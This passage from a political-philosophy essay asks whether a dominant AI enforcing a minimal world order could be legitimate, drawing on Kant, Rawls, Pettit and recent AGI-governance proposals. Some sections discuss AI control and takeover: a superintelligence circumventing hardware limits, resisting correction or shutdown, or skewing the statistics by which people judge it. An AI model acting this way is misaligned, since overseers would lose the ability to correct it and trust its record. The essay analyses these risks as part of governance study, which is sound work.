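Finally, societies might reject the terms, and they could do the most damage before the enforcer existed. Delaney considers whether China would sabotage American AI projects to avoid being disempowered, by means ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment, and about a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, for a combined chance of about 42 percent. These are personal estimates,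 but they suggest that a promise of toleration has to convince rivals while they can still prevent the order from forming.

Once the enforcer was in place, the theocracy could not overthrow it, but its people could still hide computers from inspectors, teach their children that the order was illegitimate and wait for it to weaken. If the clerics blamed the order for their empty places of worship, they might do all three without massing troops at the border. The enforcer could respond by inspecting more homes and monitoring more sermons. This would probably succeed, but it would involve the enforcer deeply in the theocracy's internal government, so the order would no longer be minimal.

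## Whether being left alone by a dominant AI is freedom

Even if a dominant AI kept every promise for centuries, people might still be unsure whether they governed themselves. Immanuel Kant distrusted any single power over the whole world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, he expected laws to lose their force as a government's territory grew, until a "soulless despotism" collapsed into anarchy. Rawls followed Kant in rejecting a world state, which he thought would be either a despotism or a fragile empire torn by regional revolts.

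### Despotism or fragile empire

A competent AI would probably avoid the fragility Kant described. He had in mind rulers whose orders weakened with distance, but an AI could stop a column of tanks as quickly in one country as in another. Regions would also have less to rebel against if they already made nearly all their own laws.

It might also avoid the kind of despotism Rawls had in mind. By "world government" he meant a single regime with the legal powers that central governments normally exercise, and an AI that doesn't collect taxes or try burglars has few of those powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable, but that while it would control organised violence, it could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members.

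In Kant's account, however, fragility also limits despotism. A despotism's collapse is terrible for the people living through it but gives their descendants a chance to start again. An AI strong enough to prevent the collapse would remove that chance, so the same competence that makes a good enforcer safer would make a bad one worse.

Kant also objected to forcing states into a world federation, however well it would govern. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, argues that he still held to the ideal of a federation with the power to enforce its laws. People who live without any law gain something even from a bad state, but a country already has laws, and a stronger power that forced it into a federation could destroy the freedoms those laws protect. Kant thought such force wrong even when the stronger power meant well, because people who want to be rid of their despot may not want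 to join a particular federation on its terms.

If Kleingeld is right, the number of rules matters less than whether societies accepted them. The enforcer may not need permission to stop the republic's tanks, since anyone may help a country under attack. But it would also limit the AI of a theocracy that had attacked no one, which on Kant's view requires the theocracy's agreement. A dominant AI could easily get the theocracy's signature, but signing would not be real agreement if the government knew it could not refuse.

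### The kindly master

Roman writers contrasted a free person with a slave, who depended on a master's will however kind the master was. Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) builds a theory of freedom on this contrast. In Pettit's theory, interfering with a person means removing one of their options, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Dominating a person means having the power to interfere with them more or less at will, even if one never uses it.

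A slave whose kindly master lets him marry, worship and go to market as he pleases still isn't free. Nobody interferes with him, but he does all this with her permission, and would lose it if she changed her mind.

Thomas Simpson (2017) gives an example of the reverse case, interference without domination, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. (He is not the Simpson who wrote *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights*.) A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. The friend interferes by keeping the key, but doesn't dominate the man, because the man set the terms. Similarly, an enforcer could stop armies without dominating anyone if the societies under it controlled how it did so.

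Suppose the enforcer has left the theocracy alone for sixty years. The clerics now want to ban newspapers imported from the republic, which would break none of the enforcer's rules. They worry about how the enforcer would react, so they drop the plan and send a delegation to thank it for its patience. Nobody has interfered with them. But Pettit thinks free people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and the clerics may have good reason for both.

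The theocracy gains nothing by thanking an AI that can only apply a fixed list. But if a state can rewrite the list, the theocracy survives only as long as that state's leaders allow it, so flattering them is prudent.

Pettit extended his theory to countries in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, every people should have a government that does not dominate it, within an international order that does not dominate the government. The threats he lists include other states, corporations, churches and bodies such as the World Bank. They can dominate a country by intimidating it or just by watching it, as an enforcer that inspected everyone's computers would. His remedies are forums in which states reason together and alliances of weak states against strong ones, but alliances would not help against a dominant AI. He dismissed a world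 state as infeasible, though in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* he allows that one might satisfy the republican ideal better.

The theocracy may not qualify for this protection. *A Republican Law of Peoples* reserves it for representative states, a restriction that *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes, and a government that consults its people but never faces an election might not count as representative. Samira has a claim either way, because the clerics control the schools that dismissed her and the courts that would take her daughter. An enforcer that weakened the clerics might make her freer in Pettit's sense and the theocracy less free, but only if she did not come to depend on the enforcer's goodwill instead of theirs.

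### Rost's six conditions

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To see what happens without this assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a narrow constitutional task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Lower levels of government keep authority over everything else. Human institutions can suspend or replace the AI, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

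Rost sets six conditions for such an arrangement, and first applies each to a human institution or a tool that people already use.

| Condition | What it requires | Existing example | What goes wrong with a superintelligence | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending | Its reasoning may be beyond human understanding | Structural; needs new theory |
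| Accountability | Overseers can inspect, question and punish | Central banks | All three checks weaken together | Depends on current technology |
| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators with six-month terms | It would have to accept limits it could overcome | Depends on current technology, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | European Commission | The gap in ability gives it uncontrolled power | Structural; needs new theory |
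| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels cannot | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | It does almost everything better, so its task keeps growing | Structural; design might fix it |
| Resilience | The wider system survives its failure | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one agent | Structural; design might fix it |

Four of the failures are structural: they would persist however engineers built the AI. Institutional design might fix two of them. Several AIs with different goals could check one another, and an independent body could rule on the limits of the AI's task. But there would be constant pressure to loosen those limits. If the AI exceeded its task to stop an epidemic, few governments would vote to punish it, and some would ask it to do more, such as run their hospitals.

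Rost thinks the other two structural failures need new theory. Rawls held that power is legitimate only if citizens can assess the reasons for using it. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS in 2016, outsiders could not see how the program worked because its developer claimed a trade secret. Disclosure could have solved that problem, but it would not help if a superintelligence reasoned in ways no human could follow. Pettit's usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution, but no reform would close the gap in ability between humans and a superintelligence.

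The checks would also stop compensating for one another's failures. When a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a new one. If three independent checks each fail 10 percent of the time, all three fail together in only one case in a thousand. But if all three depend on people being able to evaluate the AI, they could fail together in one case in ten.

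Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to sustain these checks, so part of Rost's conclusion, that the checks fail when the gap is radical, is true by definition. Whether an enforcer's overseers would face such a gap depends partly on its task. Anyone can see whether tanks crossed a border and whether the enforcer stopped them, even if nobody understands how it did so. But if the enforcer closes a laboratory because the AI there would have become dangerous in two years, people can see the closure but not whether the danger was real.

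### Whether one failure is enough

Rost considers a proposal inadequate if it fails even one of six conditions, but accepts that existing institutions don't fully satisfy all six. Critics of the European Commission say that voters cannot effectively contest its policies, and the reforms after 2008 left the Financial Stability Board without enforcement powers. Applied strictly, the rule would reject both, along with the Security Council, whose permanent members can veto action against themselves. The rule cannot help anyone choose between the enforcer and its alternatives if they all fail.

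It would be more useful to compare the theocracy's position with and without an enforcer. Without one, it might live beside a much stronger republic, whose power over it would also be uncontrolled. The enforcer would replace several possible invaders with one guardian. Whether that is an improvement depends on how likely the guardian is to abuse its power, and on whether anyone could undo the damage.

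Something close to Rost's strict rule should apply to corrigibility, because if nobody can correct or stop the AI, its other faults may be permanent. An enforcer that explained itself poorly would be much less dangerous if people could switch it off.

### If everyone is in someone's power

Simpson argues that nobody could be free by Pettit's standard. In one of his examples, a slave has three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him, though none could do it alone. If one is hostile, the slave depends on the goodwill of the other two. Simpson thinks the slave is no freer if all three are kind, since only their goodwill still protects him.

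The same reasoning applies to a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from the village well after his neighbours have sincerely given up caste. They could still change their minds and attack him together. Only other people could protect him, and they could join together against him too. If Simpson is right, an enforcer merely adds one more to the powers everyone already lives under.

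Niko Kolodny makes a similar objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023). Pettit replies to both that a hostile group which might form differs from an existing agent with the power to interfere. The villagers are not acting together and may not realise that they could. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends Dorothea Gädeke's different reply, that power dominates only when it rests on a lasting structural inequality. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom might be possible but finds its requirement of protection too vague to say definitely.

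Both replies may show that the Dalit is not dominated, but neither shows that the theocracy is free from domination. The AI that enforces the order already exists, knows what it can do and has a lasting advantage over everyone. It would only have to change its own mind to attack, whereas the villagers, even if Simpson is right about them, would first have to persuade one another, and the Dalit could argue with them.

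An enforcer with a narrow job can still dominate countries. Pettit describes a team of lifeguards who follow set plans for a few emergencies. If they also had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate everyone on the beach. An enforcer with a single rule against aggression would likewise dominate countries if nobody could challenge its decisions about what counted as aggression.

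Kolodny thinks people should object mainly to being subordinate to another person. In his view, the officials who act for a state can be someone's superiors, but the state itself cannot, because it makes no sense to rank an individual against a collective body. A state that directed a dominant AI would therefore make its leaders superior to everyone else, whereas an AI that ruled on its own judgment might not subordinate anyone to another person.

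Kolodny's reasoning works better for states and corporations than for a single AI that talks with people and surpasses them at everything, though some people might still find a machine's rule less humiliating than a neighbour's. He also thinks inequality matters less when it is limited in scope or easy to escape. A minimal enforcer's power would be limited in scope, but nobody on Earth could escape it.

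### Authority that helps people do what they should

Joseph Raz's account of authority is a better defence of the enforcer. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. Drivers, for example, have reason not to hit anyone, and they do better by obeying traffic lights than by judging every junction for themselves. Two countries that claim the same valley have reason to avoid a war over it, so an order to withdraw while an arbitrator hears the dispute could help both. Neither country would need to understand the AI's reasoning, as long as the AI had a good record.

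This account fits a short list of rules, because it justifies authority only where obeying helps. Raz also excluded matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. The clerics would put family law among those matters, though Samira might not.

As Rost points out, people must be able to judge an authority's record independently. After sixty years of peace, nobody could be sure how many wars there would have been without the enforcer, and a superintelligence could influence the statistics people used to judge it.

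Pettit's objection would stand even if the AI had a good record. A slave would still be his master's property even if she were kind and he did well to follow her excellent advice.

### Unable, not just unwilling

Pettit would be satisfied if something other than the enforcer's own will held it back. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts an internal check only if it makes the agent unable to act, as a phobia does. An AI trained to value toleration is like the kindly master, since it could interfere but prefers not to. An AI unable to carry out a plan against the theocracy's courts would not dominate them, even if it could stop every army in the world.

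Engineers could try to build this inability into the equipment. Suppose the AI controls only machines that disable vehicles and cannot travel more than 50 kilometres from a border. It could stop the republic's tanks but not reach courts in the theocracy's capital. The limit would fail if the AI could build other machines, take control of existing ones or persuade people to act for it. Anyone who could remove the limit would also hold the power to interfere that the AI lacked.

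A harder problem is that the enforcer needs access to computers inside every country to enforce its limits on AI. If the theocracy's courts and hospitals run on those computers, an enforcer that can shut down a dangerous AI can also threaten judges.

Designers could divide that power by letting the enforcer detect suspicious computing but requiring two thirds of governments to approve a shutdown. This would protect the courts fairly well, but a rival that could take over within hours might win before the governments voted. Rost also notes that nobody has demonstrated an architecture that a superintelligence could not circumvent. An AI might instead accept correction because it concluded that it should. That could be fairly safe, but by Pettit's standard people would still depend on its goodwill.

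### Contesting the enforcer's decisions

Suppose the enforcer shuts down the computers at a seminary in the theocracy and accuses its clerics of secretly training a dangerous AI. The clerics say they were translating scripture. To contest the decision, they would need to see the evidence and argue their case, without fear of reprisals, before a body the enforcer does not control. They would also need to get the computers back if they won.

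The European Union's experience shows why a hearing alone is not enough. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law takes over matters better left to member states. If the objections carry at least a third of the votes, the Commission has to review the draft, but it can still go ahead. Parliaments first triggered a review in 2012, when twelve objected to a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission did not accept their objections and said it withdrew the proposal because it lacked support among governments. If the clerics could demand only a review, the enforcer could still decide whether to return their computers.

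They might also be unable to judge the enforcer's answer, which could be a 40,000-page analysis of the seminary's code. They could ask their own AI to read it, but the enforcer's limits would keep that AI weaker than the enforcer. A weaker AI could still help, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors partly oversaw stronger models. A computer can also check every step of a formal proof, but people must first agree on a precise definition of "dangerous".

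Governments could also test the enforcer on cases where they already know the answer. Suppose the republic and the theocracy secretly set up 100 harmless computing sites that look suspicious, and the enforcer clears them all. They could then be about 95 percent confident that it wrongly accuses fewer than 3 percent of such sites, because an enforcer that wrongly accused 3 percent would clear all 100 less than 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). This works only if the enforcer cannot recognise the tests, and only for questions of fact. Such tests could not settle whether an AI loyal to scripture should count as a threat.

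The enforcer might hear every objection and answer it conscientiously but still keep the final decision. The whole world would then resemble one of Rawls's consultation hierarchies. The clerics would be in the same position as the women's council that petitions their judges, and they could hardly object, since they think a serious hearing is all that rulers owe those women. The republic's citizens would find this harder to accept, because they believe self-government includes the power to change decisions and remove the people who make them. They might reasonably think safety from invasion was worth the loss, and they would still run their own schools, courts and taxes. But by Pettit's standard, they would be free even in those matters only if something besides the enforcer's goodwill kept it from interfering.

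## Who writes, interprets and changes the rules

People could depend less on the enforcer's goodwill if they kept control of its rules. That control consists of the powers to draft the rules, certify which societies qualify for toleration, interpret the rules in hard cases, and amend the rules or end the order. Different people could hold each power.

Certifying which societies count as "decent" can matter more than drafting the rules. Suppose the rules forbid the enforcer to interfere inside a decent society, and a panel of judges certifies a theocracy because its courts consult a women's council. Twenty years later, most of the judges have retired, and their successors decide that a council counts only if it can block a law. The theocracy loses its certificate, and the enforcer may now overrule its family courts, even though the text of the rules hasn't changed. Another panel might loosen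 the standard and certify a dictatorship that jails its critics, because the judges' governments buy its oil.

Certifying a society as decent is a kind of interpreting, but more is at stake than in a ruling on who holds a disputed valley, because a society found not to be decent loses protection for everything it does. Designers could reduce this risk by protecting every society that respects the basic rights, decent or not. The panel would then have less to judge, though it would still have to decide whether a flogging is torture and whether a breakaway province is a society.

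*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests several ways to interpret the rules. A group of people or AIs could act as a court. The AI could also simulate a particular panel of people and follow what they would agree on, or work out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their power. Nobody could bribe a simulated panel, but the simulation would be hard to check, and whoever chose the panel's members would largely determine its decisions. A bargain weighted by power would give the theocracy almost no say. If one state directed the enforcer, the bargain would barely constrain that state, because it would have nearly all the power. A human court would be the easiest to watch, but a commenter on the post pointed out that powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when they could have found some.

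### The first AGI project as a world government

One group might acquire all four powers before other governments have discussed them. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, could do this.

The project would have to choose a constitution or model specification for its AI. The obvious default is for its governing board to decide unclear cases and approve any changes. If the AI led quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. The board could then choose whether to give power back, for example by publishing the AI.

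How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and whether one project can sustain it alone. It also depends on who runs the project. A company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its own government could seize it. Other countries might force a single state to share its AI by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. They would find it much harder to pressure a group of states that controlled the whole chip supply chain.

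Forethought nevertheless favours a group of states, because it especially wants to avoid autocracy. Company boards were not designed to govern political power, and a chief executive might start ignoring the board. If several governments shared control, the others could resist when one turned authoritarian. A footnote in the LessWrong version, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, gives a simple model in which each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of being authoritarian and four would have to cooperate to seize the project. The chance that all four are authoritarian is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

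That calculation assumes the leaders' inclinations are independent. If there were a 5 percent chance of a war or panic that pushed all four the same way, the total would be about 5 percent, roughly thirty times higher. A group of states would still be safer than a single leader on these numbers, but the rest of the world would find the group harder to restrain if it went wrong.

Forethought would limit membership to democracies and give each a fixed number of votes, with more for larger countries. Because the number is fixed, a country couldn't take control by multiplying its population with digital citizens, or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. If each country had one vote instead, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, and the United States would be unlikely to join.

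Fixed weights can become unfair over time. Suppose one member starts with 300 million people and 30 votes, and another with 50 million people and 5 votes. If the smaller one grows to 300 million while the larger stays the same size, each citizen of the first will have a sixth of the voting power of a citizen of the second. Forethought recognises this problem, and it wants the arrangement to be temporary partly because a world government is difficult to design.

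Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty. Without these, they might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. But Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. The theocracy would therefore receive money and a promise that its sovereignty would be respected, but it would have no vote on how that promise was interpreted.

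Forethought holds these views weakly. It considers only what becomes more desirable if the first project might turn into a world government, and accepts that other risks could outweigh that consideration. For example, a government project might concentrate power more than a company would, or handle the danger of misaligned AI less competently.

### Whether a worldwide vote would favour authoritarians

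Forethought's most controversial argument for leaving countries out of the coalition is that worldwide democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of having the military or a strong leader run their country. The figure was 31 percent in the countries it thinks most likely to join: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

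The data come from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew reports a median of 31 percent across all 24 countries, ranging from 8 percent in Sweden to 85 percent in India. The 64 percent is probably an average weighted by population. India has about two fifths of the 24 countries' people, and without India such an average would fall to roughly 50 percent. Pew's median matches Forethought's figure for the eight likely members, but this seems to be a coincidence.

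Weighting by population makes sense if the alternative is one person, one vote. But Pew asked people about their own country, and someone who wants a strong leader in Delhi may not want one ruling the world from Washington or Beijing. People can also approve of a strong leader without wanting to abolish democracy. When Pew asked what would make democracy work better, no more than 1 percent of people in any country proposed replacing it with a nondemocratic system.

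Ghassim and Pauli (2024) asked a more relevant question in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, a survey of about 42,000 people in 17 countries that randomly varied the description of a world government.

| Description | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48 percent | 58 percent |
| Democratic | 67 percent | 71 percent |
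| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69 percent | 72 percent |

Support tended to be higher in less free countries. The United States was the only country where a majority, 55 percent, opposed the democratic and limited version.

These results weaken Forethought's inference. People in less free countries may hope that a world government would give them freedoms their own rulers deny them. But the description included fair elections or other ways for citizens to take part, so the answers cannot show whom people would elect. People can also easily support an institution that does not exist and requires no sacrifice from them. The American result fits Forethought's simpler argument that worldwide democracy is probably infeasible because the United States would have to give up so much power.

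Forethought also argues that including everyone would add little moral diversity, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one more. But the number of people is a poor measure of how much their values differ. A thousand people drawn at random from the whole world would probably hold a wider range of religious and political views than a hundred million citizens of rich democracies. None of Forethought's eight countries resembles the theocracy, so people who want to live in one would probably have no one to represent them.

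### Other possible rule-makers

| Who makes the rules | Who is left out | How someone could capture the process |
|---|---|---|
| One leading state | Everyone outside it | Win one election or stage one coup |
| A coalition of democracies | Nonliberal societies and most poor countries | Control the data centres, whatever the votes say |
| A treaty among major powers | Small countries, and dissidents in large ones | Trade exceptions at other countries' expense |
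| One vote per country | Peoples without a state | Buy small states' votes |
| One vote per person | Small peoples, children and future generations | Mass-produce voters or manipulate existing ones |
| A hypothetical agreement among peoples | All actual people, since nobody votes | Decide what the imagined parties would choose |
| The AI's own judgment | Everyone | Shape the AI's values during training |

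A single leading state could act fastest, and its citizens might be able to remove a reckless leader. People in other countries would depend on those voters, who would have no obligation to them.

A treaty among major powers is probably the most realistic alternative. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts, who saw an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules on AI. CFR called this a dim prospect that would leave out most of the world. A treaty would at least give each government a reason to watch the other, but both might gladly accept rules that ignored their own dissidents.

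Giving every country one vote would prevent two governments from deciding for the rest, but a majority of UN members could represent less than 5 percent of the world's population. Weighting votes by population would give India and China more than a third of the votes and a mountain people of 40,000 almost none. Small peoples would then need protections that a majority could not easily remove.

A hypothetical agreement like the one Rawls describes has no real negotiators to bribe or threaten. But a real person has to judge what the imagined representatives would accept, and that person's own views could easily bias the answer. The method is more useful for testing a draft of the rules than for writing one. For example, it would expose the problem with the proposed exception for an invasion of Taiwan.

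An AI might be less partial than any of these people, but nobody could confirm this without already having a standard of fairness. A commenter on *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argued that even an AI built to preserve human rule would amount to a takeover. The commenter thought humans would stay in charge only if the AGI gave governments the means to prevent another AGI and then deleted itself. Calling it a takeover goes too far if people can still correct the AI and switch it off, but it is fair if the AI would resist either.

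Since each rule-maker has a different weakness, designers could divide the powers. Major powers might have to draft the first rules, because without their consent the enforcer probably could not be set up peacefully. A separate panel could certify societies, with nonliberal societies holding half the seats and a two-thirds vote required to withdraw a certificate. The theocracy would then lose its protection only if some judges from nonliberal societies agreed.

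### Liberal standards applied by liberals

The panel would still need a standard, and critics say that Rawls's is a liberal one. In *Peace or Justice?*, Audard (2006) sets out this charge, which she associates with John Gray and Barry Hindess. Rawls derived "decent" and "reasonable" from a liberal theory, and his liberal peoples decide which other societies meet the standard. He also hoped that decent societies would become more liberal on their own if liberals treated them with respect (p. 62). Some critics say this resembles the colonial "norm of civilisation". Under that norm, Western powers kept their own courts in Japan until 1899, by which time Japan had adopted legal codes modelled on European ones.

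Audard also thinks Rawls's portrait of Kazanistan overlooks the importance of negotiation in many Muslim societies. People there might keep their self-respect more easily by bargaining than by professing principles from outside their tradition.

Rawls considered whether his theory was merely Western and answered that it requires of other societies only what they can reasonably grant without accepting an inferior position (p. 121). A defender can add that every limit on toleration rests on some particular moral view. A limit drawn from scripture would be no more neutral than Rawls's, and having no limit would favour whoever held power inside each society. A ban on slavery is also not wrong just because liberals wrote it.

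This reply is a better defense of the content of the rules than of the people who apply them. Rawls requires officials to believe, sincerely and "not unreasonably", that their law serves the common good. A panel of secular liberals might consider any judge who defers to revelation unreasonable, and the theocracy would then fail this requirement however well it consulted its members.

Liberals can see the problem by imagining that the clerics certify societies, and that their standard is that a decent society does not leave its old people to live and die alone. The republic, where a third of old people live alone, might lose its protection. Its citizens would say that many of them prefer to live that way, and that the clerics had mistaken a custom for a universal duty. They would also want some of their own judges on the panel, and the clerics can reasonably ask for the same when liberals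 do the certifying.

Audard suggests that Rawls could answer his critics better if his theory aimed only to secure peace rather than a just world order. A narrower aim would leave fewer disputed standards to apply, which is a good argument for a short list of rules. But the remaining choices would still not be neutral, and the wife who cannot divorce would bear part of the burden of the agreement.

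### How long the rules should last

Even a fair panel would make mistakes, and later generations may think its standards unjust, so people need some way to change the rules. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes letting a consensus of the world's major powers amend the AI's duties or retire it. The rules would not name those powers, because countries that matter now may have few people in a century. The post compares naming them to an old treaty that still gave the Vatican significant power. But without named powers, somebody has to decide which countries count as major.

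Requiring a consensus would block good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose each of five major powers independently has an 80 percent chance of accepting a good amendment and a 30 percent chance of accepting a bad one. A unanimity rule would pass only 0.2 percent of bad amendments, but also only 33 percent of good ones. A simple majority would pass 94 percent of the good amendments and 16 percent of the bad. Designers could require unanimity to add rules and a majority to remove them. This would protect the theocracy from an enforcer with expanding powers, but it would also let three governments abolish the ban on torture.

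An expiry date would avoid some of this difficulty by forcing everyone to renegotiate. Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, which began under an interim agreement in 1964 and replaced it with a permanent one in 1973. The United States started with a majority of the votes and accepted a smaller share. But it needed partners, because an international satellite call requires a ground station at each end, and the holder of a dominant AI might not need any.

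The drafters would also have to decide what happens if the talks fail. If the old rules continue, countries that like them can keep them by refusing to agree. If the enforcer switches off, everyone loses protection on the same day, and an aggressor can prepare for that date years in advance. The drafters could compromise by keeping the ban on invasion in force during the talks but suspending the enforcer's more disputed powers, which would give the enforcer's supporters a reason to negotiate.

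*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, August 2026) argues that ordinary liberal institutions (markets and democratic government) are the best way to manage even the far future. One of its main reasons is that democracies can correct mistakes. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and remove the government, even if they didn't know the best policy in advance. Goldstein and Salib think this ability to correct mistakes will matter more as the future becomes harder to predict and bad policies become easier to entrench.

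Goldstein and Salib contrast this approach with two proposals for reaching a good future. One is the philosopher William MacAskill's *viatopia*, an intermediate society that is well placed to steer itself toward a wonderful outcome. Its expected value must be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine that a coup by a small group of well-meaning people would have a 20 percent chance of creating a society worth 50 percent of the maximum, while liberal institutions would certainly produce one worth 45 percent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 percent, but it offers the only chance of reaching the 50 percent that viatopia requires.

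MacAskill doesn't have to endorse the coup, since someone can aim for viatopia and still consider the odds. His suggestions are also mostly liberal, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge. The example is a better objection to anyone who would seize control of the first dominant AI because they trusted themselves to use it well.

The other proposal is the *long reflection*, a period of perhaps centuries in which a secure humanity works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing at 3 percent a year would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. They argue that people could spend those 200 years preparing for such change only if they first prevented it, perhaps by banning space settlement or AI development. If people instead asked a superintelligence to do the reflecting in an hour, they would have to choose whether to impose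 its conclusions or let it argue for them like anyone else.

A society could keep growing while postponing only a few irreversible steps, which weakens the growth argument. A night watchman that blocked early claims to other galaxies would do roughly that. But whoever decided which steps are irreversible would hold another large power over everyone's future, and Goldstein and Salib are right to ask who that would be.

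Their case is harder to apply to a dominant AI. They doubt that values will become locked in, partly because the best-known argument for lock-in depends on a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and they think elections, divided government and individual rights help prevent one. A minimal order under a dominant AI would begin with such an institution. Voters can remove a government only if soldiers and officials accept the result, and a vote to end the enforcer's mandate would achieve nothing if the enforcer could ignore it.

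Goldstein and Salib also accept that some rules should be very hard to change. If AIs could vote, their owners could manufacture supporters, so a constitution might have to limit the share of votes that AIs cast. The same reasoning supports entrenching the protection of small peoples in a minimal order while letting most other rules expire. The far future they imagine resembles a minimal order, with many self-governing planets in a hierarchy of federations that demand less as they cover more people. But they expect democratic government throughout, which the theocracy lacks.

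### Who writes the rules now

The companies that build leading AI models now write most of the documents that govern those models. Anthropic writes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI writes a Model Spec for its own models. Each company also decides how to train a model on its document and can revise the document later. The model then interprets the text in millions of conversations, usually without anyone checking its interpretation. People outside these companies can criticise the documents but have no vote on them. Their lack of a vote matters much less now than it would under a dominant AI, because users can switch to another model and governments can regulate the companies.

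So far, governments have mostly asked companies to follow safety procedures. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump brought together several top executives in September and that they signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. On November 9, governments and companies signed the Paris Call. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

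Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' known risks and to maintain ways of shutting down models within their control. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards. The declaration contains no penalties or deadlines, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. If companies keep the shutdown promise, it could help preserve the power to end an AI-dominated order. But the declaration doesn't address what an AI may enforce against a foreign government, or who would decide.

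UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on November 23 for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He spoke at a summit in Barbados, where the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that all countries should be free to develop, try out and use AI in their own way. An enforcer that limited everyone's AI would restrict that freedom. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of computing power, which could give small countries some practical influence over the technology.

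The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Governments still have to agree on common safety baselines and ways to verify them, and taking part in the dialogue does not give them a vote on binding rules. Any permanent member could also veto a binding measure that needed the Council's approval.

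One of the principles Guterres gave the Council, that humans must always keep control over life-and-death decisions, would already limit a future enforcer. An AI that disabled the republic's tanks without hurting anyone might comply, but one that decided on its own to fire on the crews would not, even if the invasion was plainly illegal. Someone would have to choose the human who makes that decision, and that person's nationality would matter to both the republic and the theocracy.
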